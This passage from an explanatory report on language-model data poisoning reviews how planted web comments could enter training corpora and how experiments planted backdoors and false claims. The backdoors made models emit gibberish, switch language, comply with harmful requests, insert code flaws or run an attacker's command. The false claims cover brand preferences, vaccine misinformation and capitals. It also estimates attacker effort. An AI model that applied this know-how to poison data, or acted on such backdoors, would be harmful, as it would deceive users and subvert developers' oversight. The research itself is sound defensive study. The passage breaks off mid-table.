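
Graf and colleagues suggest a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for a lower chance of inclusion. They consider this feasible with automated posting.

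Only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages would receive a planted comment, because 96.6% of the pages have no comment system. If the attacker could use only forms that don't require an account, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to search roughly 800,000 pages to post the same number of comments.

Tarnwick's rival would need far fewer documents, since 17 were enough to give the false answer a majority in the earlier example. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the rival would have to try about 13,000 pages to get 17 into the corpus. A well-covered subject would require many more.

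### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Programmatic advertising lets advertisers buy space on thousands of websites at once, with automated auctions selecting the advertisements as each page loads. Graf and colleagues tested whether this could place text in Common Crawl's saved copies of those pages. They found more than 1 million advertising slots in the saved code of 330,567 pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement, because Common Crawl doesn't run the scripts that fill the slots.

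The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the scripts. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of the advertising units sat in separate frames that text extraction could not reach. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all stray program code and topic links generated by Google, with nothing written by an advertiser. The chance that an advertiser's text survives extraction is therefore close to zero, however many advertisements someone buys. Graf and colleagues did not test sponsored articles or other advertisements that a site's owner places directly, which may be part of the page's ordinary text.

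Rewriting has a more mixed effect. Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues added several kinds of poison to pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Share of documents where it survived |
|---|---|---|
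| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful answers | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claims that one product or company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting destroyed nearly all the gibberish and most of the triggers, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived, as expected from a good paraphrase, which keeps the meaning while changing the wording. Rewriting therefore protects much better against backdoors than against triggerless poisoning. If a developer rewrote every page and discarded the originals, the inclusion probability for such claims would fall from 0.13% to about 0.085%. An attacker would then have to try about 290,000 pages, instead of 190,000, to get 250 of them into the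 corpus.

The planted claims in this test were opinions, such as that Pfizer's vaccine is better than Moderna's. A rewriting model might correct a blatant factual error, such as a false capital city, more often than an opinion. It would be less likely to have the information needed to correct a false claim that Tarnwick recalled a kettle.

### How reliable is the 0.13% estimate?

Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on real websites, because that could have harmed the sites or their users. Their estimate therefore doesn't account for spam filters that block a comment or moderators who delete it. It also starts with pages that Common Crawl has already saved, but a new comment can enter a corpus only if the crawler visits the page again while the comment is still there. For both reasons, the true probability is lower than the estimate.

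The estimate also depends on Dolma 3's filters, and other developers may filter much more strictly. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the same series, describes a classifier that scores pages for educational quality. When selecting high-quality web text for a later stage of training, the model's developers considered two cut-offs, one that kept 20.3% of documents and another that kept only 5.8%.

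If Dolma 3's quality step had kept 5.8% of comment pages instead of 47.1%, the inclusion probability would have been about 0.016%, and reaching the target of 250 documents would have taken about 1.5 million pages. This is a rough illustration, because comment pages may not pass such a classifier at the average rate.

It is also uncertain how deduplication affects planted text. It made no difference to survival in the HalfLife analysis, but that test used a sample from a single crawl, which probably contained few copies of the same page. Ettinger and colleagues compared documents across 104 crawls and removed three-quarters of the documents. When they found near-duplicates, they kept the most recently crawled version, so a planted comment might survive only if it was still on the page at the latest crawl.

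The largest gap in the evidence is about commercial chatbots. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the crawlers of major AI laboratories may differ from Common Crawl in which pages they visit, how often they return and what they filter out. This kind of poisoning would be nearly impossible if a laboratory excluded comments entirely, but a laboratory with looser filters could be more exposed than Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure is best read as an estimate for one open pipeline under conditions that favour the attacker.

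### Published datasets and fine-tuning data

Planted text can also enter a corpus through datasets that other developers have assembled. Dolma 3's scientific papers from arXiv, an online archive, came from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, which had taken them from another called RedPajama. If someone had altered the papers in RedPajama, the changes could have passed into Proof-Pile-2 and then Dolma 3 without further action by the attacker.

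Olmo 3 also went through midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training. Much of the data came from previously published datasets, including collections of questions, instructions and worked solutions. Another 5.9% consisted of questions and answers generated from Reddit posts. A false claim on Reddit could reach the model as the answer to a question, if it survived the conversion. Because midtraining comes late, the model also has less remaining training in which to forget a planted claim.

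A hired contractor can also plant text in fine-tuning data, as can anyone who publishes a dataset for others to use. That text can affect more than fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues reused an instruction dataset from an earlier project, Tulu 3, in midtraining, so a false answer written for fine-tuning one model could end up in the training data for the next base model.

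## How much planted text shifts what a model says on a topic?

In controlled experiments, planted text making up only 0.001% of a pretraining corpus has shifted what models say on a topic. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, this amount shifted the preference between two brands by about 11 percentage points before post-training, and ten times as much text shifted it by about 19. After post-training, only two or three points of the shift remained. Two other groups found that planted claims persisted after post-training, but they used different text, measures and training recipes.

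### Planted preferences and factual errors

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from the Dolma corpus. For their belief-manipulation attack, they chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and picked at random which product in each pair the planted text would favour. They also used 50 factual comparisons, for which the planted text always gave the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar.

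GPT-4o then wrote 50 questions about each pair, with one reply to each question for each side. The researchers planted 40 of them with the reply they wanted and kept the other ten for testing. The planted conversations copied the chat formats of five existing models, but not the format the researchers' own models would later use, because an attacker would not know it in advance.

If the planted text was spread evenly, a poison rate of 0.1% comes to about 1 million planted tokens per comparison. Such a conversation is perhaps 50 tokens long, so each of the 4,000 conversations must have appeared hundreds of times. The researchers added the conversations after the rest of the text had been cleaned, so deduplication could not remove the copies.

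Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example replies, followed by preference training. Both stages used public conversation data chosen to make the models helpful and safe, with no planted text.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on held-out questions by comparing the probabilities of two prewritten replies, one for each side. They counted the attack as successful if the planted side's reply was more probable. The poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than unpoisoned models of the same size, for both products and facts, and the bias remained after both stages of post-training. The bias showed no clear pattern with model size.

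The researchers also published a few replies that the models wrote themselves. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model answered no and gave areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. Both figures are far too small and appear to be made up to fit the claim. This single reply confirms that a planted falsehood can reach a chatbot's written answers, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

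Zhang and colleagues also found a lasting effect at a poison rate of 0.001%, but only for the backdoor that produces gibberish. They used this backdoor for the low-rate tests because it was their most potent attack, and they tested belief manipulation only at 0.1%. Their one unsuccessful attack was meant to plant a trigger that would make models comply with harmful requests. Even before any safety training, the models had not learned to give coherent replies of this kind, which is much harder to learn than favouring one of two named products.

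Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a corpus through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for the original OLMo, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be nearly 0.3% of the corpus. But 0.1% of a corpus is a very large amount of text for a single topic. To match the experiment, the attacker would have to devote more than a third of those alterations to the same 100 comparisons.

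### One brand comparison at three poison rates

Graf and colleagues tested lower rates on smaller models. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. Each model received about 40 tokens per parameter, or 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest and 52 billion for the largest.

The researchers reused three of the earlier product pairs, planting text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Each poisoned model received text about only one pair. They wrote 60 questions and answers per pair by hand, giving varied reasons for the preference, such as comfort, safety or cost. They planted 40 and used the other 20 for testing.

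The test compared how likely a model was to give an answer favouring the planted brand with how likely it was to give the same answer with the brand names swapped. A score of 50% means no overall preference, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, from a clean model of the same size. The planted text here had "User" and "Assistant" labels.

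| Model size | Stage | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | Base model | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 65 million | After fine-tuning | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | Base model | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 |
| 260 million | After fine-tuning | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | Base model | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |
| 1.3 billion | After fine-tuning | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

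In the largest base model, the first tenfold increase in planted text added 7.5 points and the next added only 0.3. The claim-share formula predicts this levelling off. The web probably contains few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault, so planted text soon makes up nearly all the comparisons in the corpus, and adding more hardly changes the claim share.

The largest base model's score peaked at 71.5%, although the claim share must have been close to 100%. Why the effect stopped growing at that level is harder to explain, but repetition may be part of the reason. At a rate of 0.1%, this model trained on about 52 million planted tokens, so each of the 40 texts would have appeared roughly 26,000 times in its training data. The model could have memorised them without fully extending the preference to the reasons in the 20 test questions.

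At the same poison rate, models of different sizes also train on very different amounts of planted text. At 0.001%, the largest model trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, or roughly 10,000 short exchanges, while the smallest trained on about 500 exchanges. The larger model may have shifted more partly because it saw more planted text.

Planting even 10,000 exchanges by posting comments on websites would be a big job. At the 0.13% inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages. The attacker would also need far more than 40 different wordings to get past deduplication. That is for a corpus of 52 billion tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions.

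The labels made little difference to the base models. Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment at a rate of 0.1% with the labels "Q" and "A", and again with no labels. The 1.3-billion-parameter base model shifted by 19.3 and 18.2 points respectively, compared with 19.0 for the original format. This matters because a developer could easily filter out text that looks like a chatbot transcript, but not ordinary questions and answers.

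After fine-tuning, the shift in the largest model was 2.2 points for the "Q" and "A" text and −0.3 points, effectively zero, for the unlabelled text. But in the two smallest models, the unlabelled text left the largest shift of the three formats, at 9.0 and 7.7 points.

The clean models in this experiment received no additional text about the brands, so they are not matched controls. The planted answers tend to name the favoured brand more often than its competitor, and some of the shift may come from how often the name appeared in training. A matched control would have been trained on neutral sentences that mentioned each brand equally often.

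### What a shift in likelihood means for users

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Tarnwick or its rival makes safer kettles. The model gives the exact sentence "Tarnwick makes safer kettles" a probability of 0.02%, and the same sentence about the rival 0.01%. After poisoning, the figures are 0.01% for Tarnwick and 0.03% for the rival. The rival's share of the two sentences' combined probability has risen from 33% to 75%, a shift of 42 points. But 99.96% of replies would still be something else, and many of them might say both brands are safe.

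A model can express an opinion in thousands of ways, so the opinion could be common even though each sentence has a low probability. If poisoning made all the pro-rival wordings three times as likely, users might well notice. Comparing two fixed sentences shows which one the model now favors, but not how often a user would read the planted opinion. Measuring that requires having the model write many replies and counting those that express the opinion.

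It is also not entirely clear what the scores measure. Graf and colleagues describe them as how often a model prefers the planted brand. But with 20 test questions for each of three brand pairs, a simple count could produce only multiples of one-sixtieth, or about 1.7 points. The published scores aren't such multiples, so they may be averages of relative probabilities. In that case, a 19-point rise could mean a moderate change on every question or a complete reversal on a few.

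The shift that remains after fine-tuning is small. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model scored 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. If the difference carried over to written replies, about 26 more of every 1,000 replies that chose a brand would choose the planted one. No single user would notice that, but a company whose product came up in millions of conversations might still benefit. In a chatbot that always picks the most probable continuation, the shift would change the answer only when the two brands were already nearly tied.

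### Medical misinformation in written answers

In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, Alber and colleagues examined what poisoned models wrote. They used the Pile, an open corpus that includes medical literature from the PubMed database. According to TechSpot, they selected 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The corpus contained more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents.

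GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles. In the first poisoned versions of the corpus, the articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on those versions produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

The researchers then reduced the amount of misinformation to find out how little would still have an effect. In their best-known result, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation and reported "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content," as quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

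The phrase could mean a rise of 4.8 percentage points or a rise of 4.8% relative to the clean model's rate. If a clean model's answers were harmful 10% of the time, the poisoned model's rate would be 14.8% on the first reading and about 10.5% on the second. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same poison rate. That figure is a share of all answers, with no clean model for comparison, so it doesn't show which reading is correct.

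The choice of questions may also have affected the result. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, describes the test prompts as adversarial, which suggests that the researchers designed them to elicit bad answers. Ordinary questions from patients might produce harmful answers less often.

NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, calls the increase in the risk of harm at 0.001% significant. The poisoned models still performed about as well as the control models on all five medical benchmarks, so most of what they had learned was evidently intact. The results therefore don't support the claim in Tangermann's article that "the entire thing falls apart" at this rate.

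Those benchmark scores are the most worrying part of the study, because a developer relying on them would have had no reason to suspect a problem. A broad exam contains few questions on any one subject. If five of 1,000 questions concern vaccines, getting all five wrong lowers the score by half a percentage point. Multiple-choice questions may also miss harmful advice that appears when a model writes freely. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between their poisoned and clean models on eight general benchmarks.

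Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned models. TechSpot reports that neither better prompts nor instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example tasks and answers) worked, and that the team instead built a tool to screen the models' output.

### Why do the studies disagree about post-training?

The table compares the three experiments. For Alber and colleagues, the number of planted tokens refers to the vaccine test.

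| | Zhang and colleagues | Alber and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Conversations with an assistant | Medical articles | Short questions and answers |
| Planted tokens per model | 100 million, across 100 comparisons | 1 million | 26,000 to 52 million, on one comparison |
| Measure | Which of two replies is more probable | Harmful content in written answers | Which of two replies is more probable |
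| Post-training | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | Instruction tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Effect afterwards | Measurable bias | Harm remained | 2.3 to 3.3 points in the largest model, with labelled conversations |

Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as surviving post-training. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect afterward. Their tests relied on conversation, so they give only sample replies for their base models, and their results can't be used to work out how much of the original bias post-training removed. Graf and colleagues measured the shift before and after post-training. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift and the 1.3-billion-parameter model about 14%. The two findings are compatible, because an effect can lose most of its strength and still be measurable.

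The remaining effect in the largest model is small enough that it could be due to chance. The shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points hardly vary, although the highest poison rate was 100 times the lowest. They come without margins of error, and each is an average over only three brand pairs. However, all three are positive, as is the shift for the "Q" and "A" text, which suggests that a small effect remains.

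Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because the two smallest models tested by Zhang and colleagues were about as large as the two largest tested by Graf and colleagues. Graf's team found that larger models generally kept less of the shift, but Zhang's team saw no clear trend up to 7 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether planted preferences would disappear entirely in commercial models. The dose doesn't explain the disagreement either. At the highest poison rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model from Graf's team received about 50 times as much planted text per comparison as the models from Zhang's team, assuming that Zhang's team divided its planted text evenly among comparisons.

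The format of the text may explain some of the difference. A model is more likely to repeat a claim in conversation if it learned the claim from conversations. Zhang and colleagues used five chat formats, which may have helped the bias carry over to a sixth. This explanation fits the unlabelled text that left no trace in the largest fine-tuned model. It doesn't fit the results of Alber and colleagues, who planted articles rather than conversations and found that the harm still outlasted instruction tuning.

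Some of the apparent loss of preference after fine-tuning may also come from a change in the test's format. Graf and colleagues questioned each base model in the same format as its planted text, but the fine-tuned models in a standard chat format. Questioning a fine-tuned model in the original format would show whether the preference had gone or was just harder to bring out.

The training recipes also differed. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models for two passes on safety and chat examples from Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. Zhang and colleagues used older datasets and then added preference training, but the bias remained. Fine-tuning can weaken a brand preference even when the data never mentions the brands, because every update changes weights that the preference may depend on. A recipe that changes the weights more should remove more of the preference. Testing this would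 require applying both recipes to the same poisoned model, which neither group did.

The kind of claim may matter just as much. A chatbot asked to choose between two carmakers can avoid taking sides, and fine-tuning on chat examples may encourage it to. Answering a question about vaccine side effects requires medical content, which the model gets mostly from pretraining. Planted facts might therefore survive fine-tuning better than planted preferences, although both survived in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

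In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with about 250 documents but did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. They suggest that further training on clean data may remove some backdoors.

Churina and colleagues poisoned models after post-training, the reverse of the usual order. They think the additional training overwrote the models' conversational skills, which would explain why the justifications broke down while the false answers persisted. Here too, later training seems to have overridden earlier training.

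The evidence applies only indirectly to Tarnwick's rival, because none of the three experiments planted a claim about an obscure company. Their topics were Pfizer, Boeing and vaccines, which all have extensive coverage. A false recall claim about Tarnwick should need far less text, and a chatbot can't easily sidestep a factual claim. But the rival could most easily plant an ordinary comment with no chat labels, and that format had no measurable effect on the largest fine-tuned model.

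## Do larger models and corpora need more poison?

Larger models and corpora apparently don't need more poison for a simple backdoor. About 250 planted documents were enough in every model that Souly and colleagues tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Changing what a model says about a familiar topic may take more, because a false claim has to compete with accurate text, and a larger corpus usually contains more accurate text.

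### The 250-document experiment

Earlier researchers usually set the amount of poison as a percentage of the corpus. This made attacks on large models look impractical, because larger models train on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. At a poison rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens.

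In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tested the alternative, that the absolute number of planted documents matters. They pretrained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

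Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. If a model gives the *N* tokens it writes the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

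perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

A text has a perplexity of 50 if the model assigned every token a one-in-50 chance. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to make the text noticeably worse.

The table gives results for 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total. The perplexity figures are approximate readings from charts Anthropic published.

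| Model size | Training tokens | Poison rate | Rise in perplexity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

With 500 documents, the rises were closer together across the four sizes, at about 355 to 460. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

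If anything, the larger models needed slightly less poison. In the charts, the backdoor appeared in the two largest models after they had trained on roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, while the smallest needed about 150 to 250. The larger models may also have come close to learning the backdoor when given only 100 planted documents, which were too few to install it.

### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

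A second set of experiments used a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many planted samples the model had trained on, and the rate made little difference.

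The number of planted samples needed is not always 250, even for simple backdoors, because it depends somewhat on how the samples are arranged. A model trains on texts in batches and updates its weights once per batch. When a batch contained many planted samples, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In one test that used batches made up entirely of planted text, four batches (about 4,100 samples) were enough whether they came a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end.

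Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack succeeded. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 planted examples produced the switch to German in more than 80% of tests, again over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, mattered much more. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, raising it 16-fold cut the number of planted examples needed from 90 to 20.

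The researchers also fitted equations to these results. For the GPT-3.5-turbo language switch, with *n* examples in total and *β* of them planted, they obtained

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

For a success rate of 80%, this equation implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required *β* by only about 17%. Its absolute numbers are lower than the experiment's, probably because of rounding, so the relative increase is more informative. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations could fit the same data. For Pythia, the best-fitting equation did not include dataset size.

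Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. The researchers then simulated post-training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo after 50 to 100 examples and almost eliminated it in Pythia. These examples directly discouraged the planted behaviour, so ordinary post-training might have less effect. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic safety training on backdoors planted during pretraining, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

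### Why a backdoor may need only a fixed dose

Larger models generally learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this can offset the dilution from extra clean text. But it can't be the whole explanation. When they kept the model at 600 million parameters and halved or doubled the usual amount of clean text, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of planted documents.

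Another likely reason is that nothing in the clean text counteracts the backdoor, though this is an inference from how training works and is not stated in the paper. If a trigger appears only in planted documents, gibberish follows it every time, so the planted continuation has a share of 100% in the claim-share formula however large the corpus is. More clean text still gives the model more time to forget between planted documents, but this evidently did not prevent learning, even in the largest run that used 250 planted documents, where one appeared about every billion tokens.

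A false claim about a known topic does compete with accurate texts. If a corpus grows tenfold and its mix of subjects stays the same, the number of accurate texts on each subject also grows tenfold, but an attacker still has only 250 documents.

| Planted content | Competing texts, original corpus | Planted share | Competing texts, larger corpus | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare trigger | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
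| False claim about a little-known company | 20 | 93% | 200 | 56% |
| False claim about a well-covered topic | 10,000 | 2.4% | 100,000 | 0.25% |

To keep the same claim share in a corpus ten times larger, the attacker would have to plant ten times as many documents, keeping the poison rate constant. An obscure subject may be an exception. If the web contains only 20 accurate texts about Tarnwick's recall history and the original corpus already has all of them, crawling more of the web won't add any. A false claim about Tarnwick could then need about the same number of planted documents in either corpus, much as a backdoor does.

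These shares are illustrations, and real answers can differ from them. But they show why the 250-document result can't be applied to every kind of poisoning. Souly and colleagues planted no false claims about a topic, so their experiment doesn't directly show how many documents it would take to change a model's answer about vaccines or a politician.

Other accounts often drop this qualification. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, says in general terms that how well poisoning works depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. It adds that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treats the result as undermining the idea that larger datasets dilute the risk. That conclusion is reasonable for simple backdoors, but dilution should still help against false claims on well-covered topics. *Compositional Threat Analysis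 of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful. It notes that the experiment produced gibberish and does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

### Converting a poison rate into a dose

Experiments that report a poison rate are hard to compare with those that report a number of documents. The conversion is

**number of planted texts = poison rate × training tokens / tokens per planted text**

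For the largest model in the brand-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues, which trained on about 52 billion tokens, the lowest rate of 0.001% gives

0.00001 × 52 billion = 520,000 planted tokens

520,000 / 50 ≈ 10,000 exposures

The figure of 50 tokens per text is an estimate based on an average length of 37.5 words. There were only 40 distinct texts for each brand pair, so the model trained on each one about 260 times. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same rate would mean 2 million exposures.

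The 250 documents in the backdoor experiment averaged about 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000, nearly as many as these 10,000 exposures contained. Comparing "only 250 documents" with "0.001% of the corpus" therefore makes the first amount seem smaller than it is. Which unit matters depends on what is hard for the attacker. Someone posting short comments has to place each one separately, but Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee one page a place in the corpus could simply make that page longer.

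The conversion also allows a rough test of whether triggerless poisoning depends on the rate or the dose. Some of the smaller models that Graf and colleagues trained at a high rate received about as much planted text as larger models at a tenth of that rate. The table pairs these models and gives the shifts in percentage points.

| Models compared | Planted tokens | Base-model shifts | Shifts after fine-tuning |
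|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million and 709 million | 260,000 and 284,000 | 9.5 and 11.1 | 5.5 and 1.5 |
| 150 million and 1.3 billion | 600,000 and 520,000 | 16.0 and 11.2 | 5.3 and 2.3 |
| 65 million and 709 million | 2.6 million and 2.8 million | 18.6 and 17.6 | 7.4 and 2.7 |
| 150 million and 1.3 billion | 6.0 million and 5.2 million | 20.1 and 18.7 | 5.6 and 3.3 |

In three of the four pairs, the base models shifted by similar amounts, even though the larger model had trained on about ten times as much text. So a roughly constant dose may also work for some triggerless attacks. This is consistent with the argument about competing text, because there was probably very little of it for these brand comparisons. Testing whether the required dose grows with the corpus would require repeating the experiment on a heavily discussed question.

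After fine-tuning, however, the larger model kept a smaller shift in every pair. If that pattern is real, changing a larger chatbot's preferences would take more planted text than changing a smaller one's.

### Do larger models learn harmful data faster?

The idea that larger models might be easier to poison predates the 250-document result. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the experiment isolates the effect of model size better than one in which the corpus also grows.

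Two of their three tests used no trigger. In one, they added hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News personality, to the training data and measured bias on questions left out of it. Larger models generally became more biased. In the other, they added examples of compliance with harmful requests, and larger models again learned more from them. The third test used a backdoor that makes a model insert flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2025. Larger models also tended to learn this more, but the trend could have been due to chance.

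Contrary to the trend, larger Gemma 2 models learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this could be due to distillation (training a model on another model's output), or that the smallest version could have been unusually vulnerable. They also tested some of OpenAI's commercial models through its fine-tuning service, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score for bias against Biden.

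These results are for fine-tuning. In the poisoned runs, at least 0.5% of the data was poison, which is 500 times the lowest rate in the brand experiment. Planted examples at such high rates, late in training, compete with far less other text than a claim scattered through a pretraining corpus does.

More recent work on pretraining also found that larger models were more vulnerable, but 250 documents were not enough. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues studied backdoors that make an AI agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison rate of 0.1%, and then gave them the same clean post-training. They tested each prompt 32 times. With the more effective of two triggers, the agent ran the command at least once on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

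In separate single runs with 250 documents, the success rate after post-training was 0% at all three sizes. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. A backdoor that survives post-training and affects an agent's actions may therefore need many more poisoned documents than one that makes a base model produce gibberish. The experiment doesn't show how much of this difference is due to the more complex behaviour and how much to the post-training.

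Even for simple behaviours, the number of planted examples needed may stay constant only within limits. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a fine-tuning study, taught models to answer "Michael" in German without doing so on control prompts. For Qwen3-8B, 1,500 planted examples gave peak success rates of 42% to 62% with every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. But with only 500 planted examples, adding clean data lowered the success rate once batches contained fewer than one planted example on average. With 100,000 clean examples, the behaviour disappeared when the number of planted examples was cut from 500 to 400. Clean data sometimes helped the attack, too, since without any, even 100,000 planted examples gave a success rate of at most 4%.

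*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far training has progressed. Its scaling results measure general damage, through how well poisoned models predict clean text, so they can't show how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor or a false claim.

### Untested sizes

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, and many are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the constant-dose trend will continue as models grow. The fine-tuning experiments included open models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they don't show what happens when the poison is a tiny part of a pretraining corpus.

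Souly and colleagues also tested no more than 260 billion tokens of training text, while commercial models train on trillions. Their highest ratio was 40 tokens per parameter, which they used only for their two smaller models. Many developers train small models for much longer than that, which gives the effect of a planted text more time to fade.

The evidence is thinnest for triggerless poisoning. Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to repeat false comparisons, but used only one poison rate. Graf and colleagues varied the rate, but only in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. None of these experiments kept the same number of false documents about a well-covered topic while enlarging both the model and the corpus, which would be necessary to find out whether larger chatbots are harder to mislead.

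## Does a planted claim spread to other answers, and can it be corrected?

A planted claim can affect answers to questions that don't mention it, but how far it spreads varies widely. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capital cities. When asked directly, the models nearly always preferred the false city, but they seldom used it in a guessing game. False facts planted through thousands of varied documents spread much further. Training on the truth usually restores the correct answer to a direct question, although in one experiment it left poisoned models unable to play the game.

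### Guess the capital

Tian and Rizoiu wanted to know whether a model that names the wrong capital also makes wrong decisions that depend on it. Each of their eight models trained on 1,000 false statements for each target country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and its matched control trained on true ones. None of the training text mentioned the game, which works like this:

1. A board shows eight cities: the true capital, the planted one and six others.
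2. The model never sees the whole board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions from memory, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities.
3. Each city appears in a different combination of questions, so each would produce its own pattern of seven answers if it were the capital.
4. A fixed rule picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers.

Any two patterns differ on four questions, so a single wrong answer never changes the pick. Berlin is picked over Paris only if the model's answers match Berlin's pattern on at least three of the four questions where the two differ, or on two if a tie-break also favours Berlin. The rule is the same for every model, so any difference between the picks for a poisoned model and its control must come from their answers.

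For the direct questions, the researchers gave each model unfinished sentences about a country's capital and checked whether the true or the false city was the more likely ending. The table shows percentages averaged over five training runs. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Direct questions favouring the false capital | False picks in the game, control | False picks in the game, poisoned | Correct picks, control | Correct picks, poisoned |
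|---|---|---|---|---|---|
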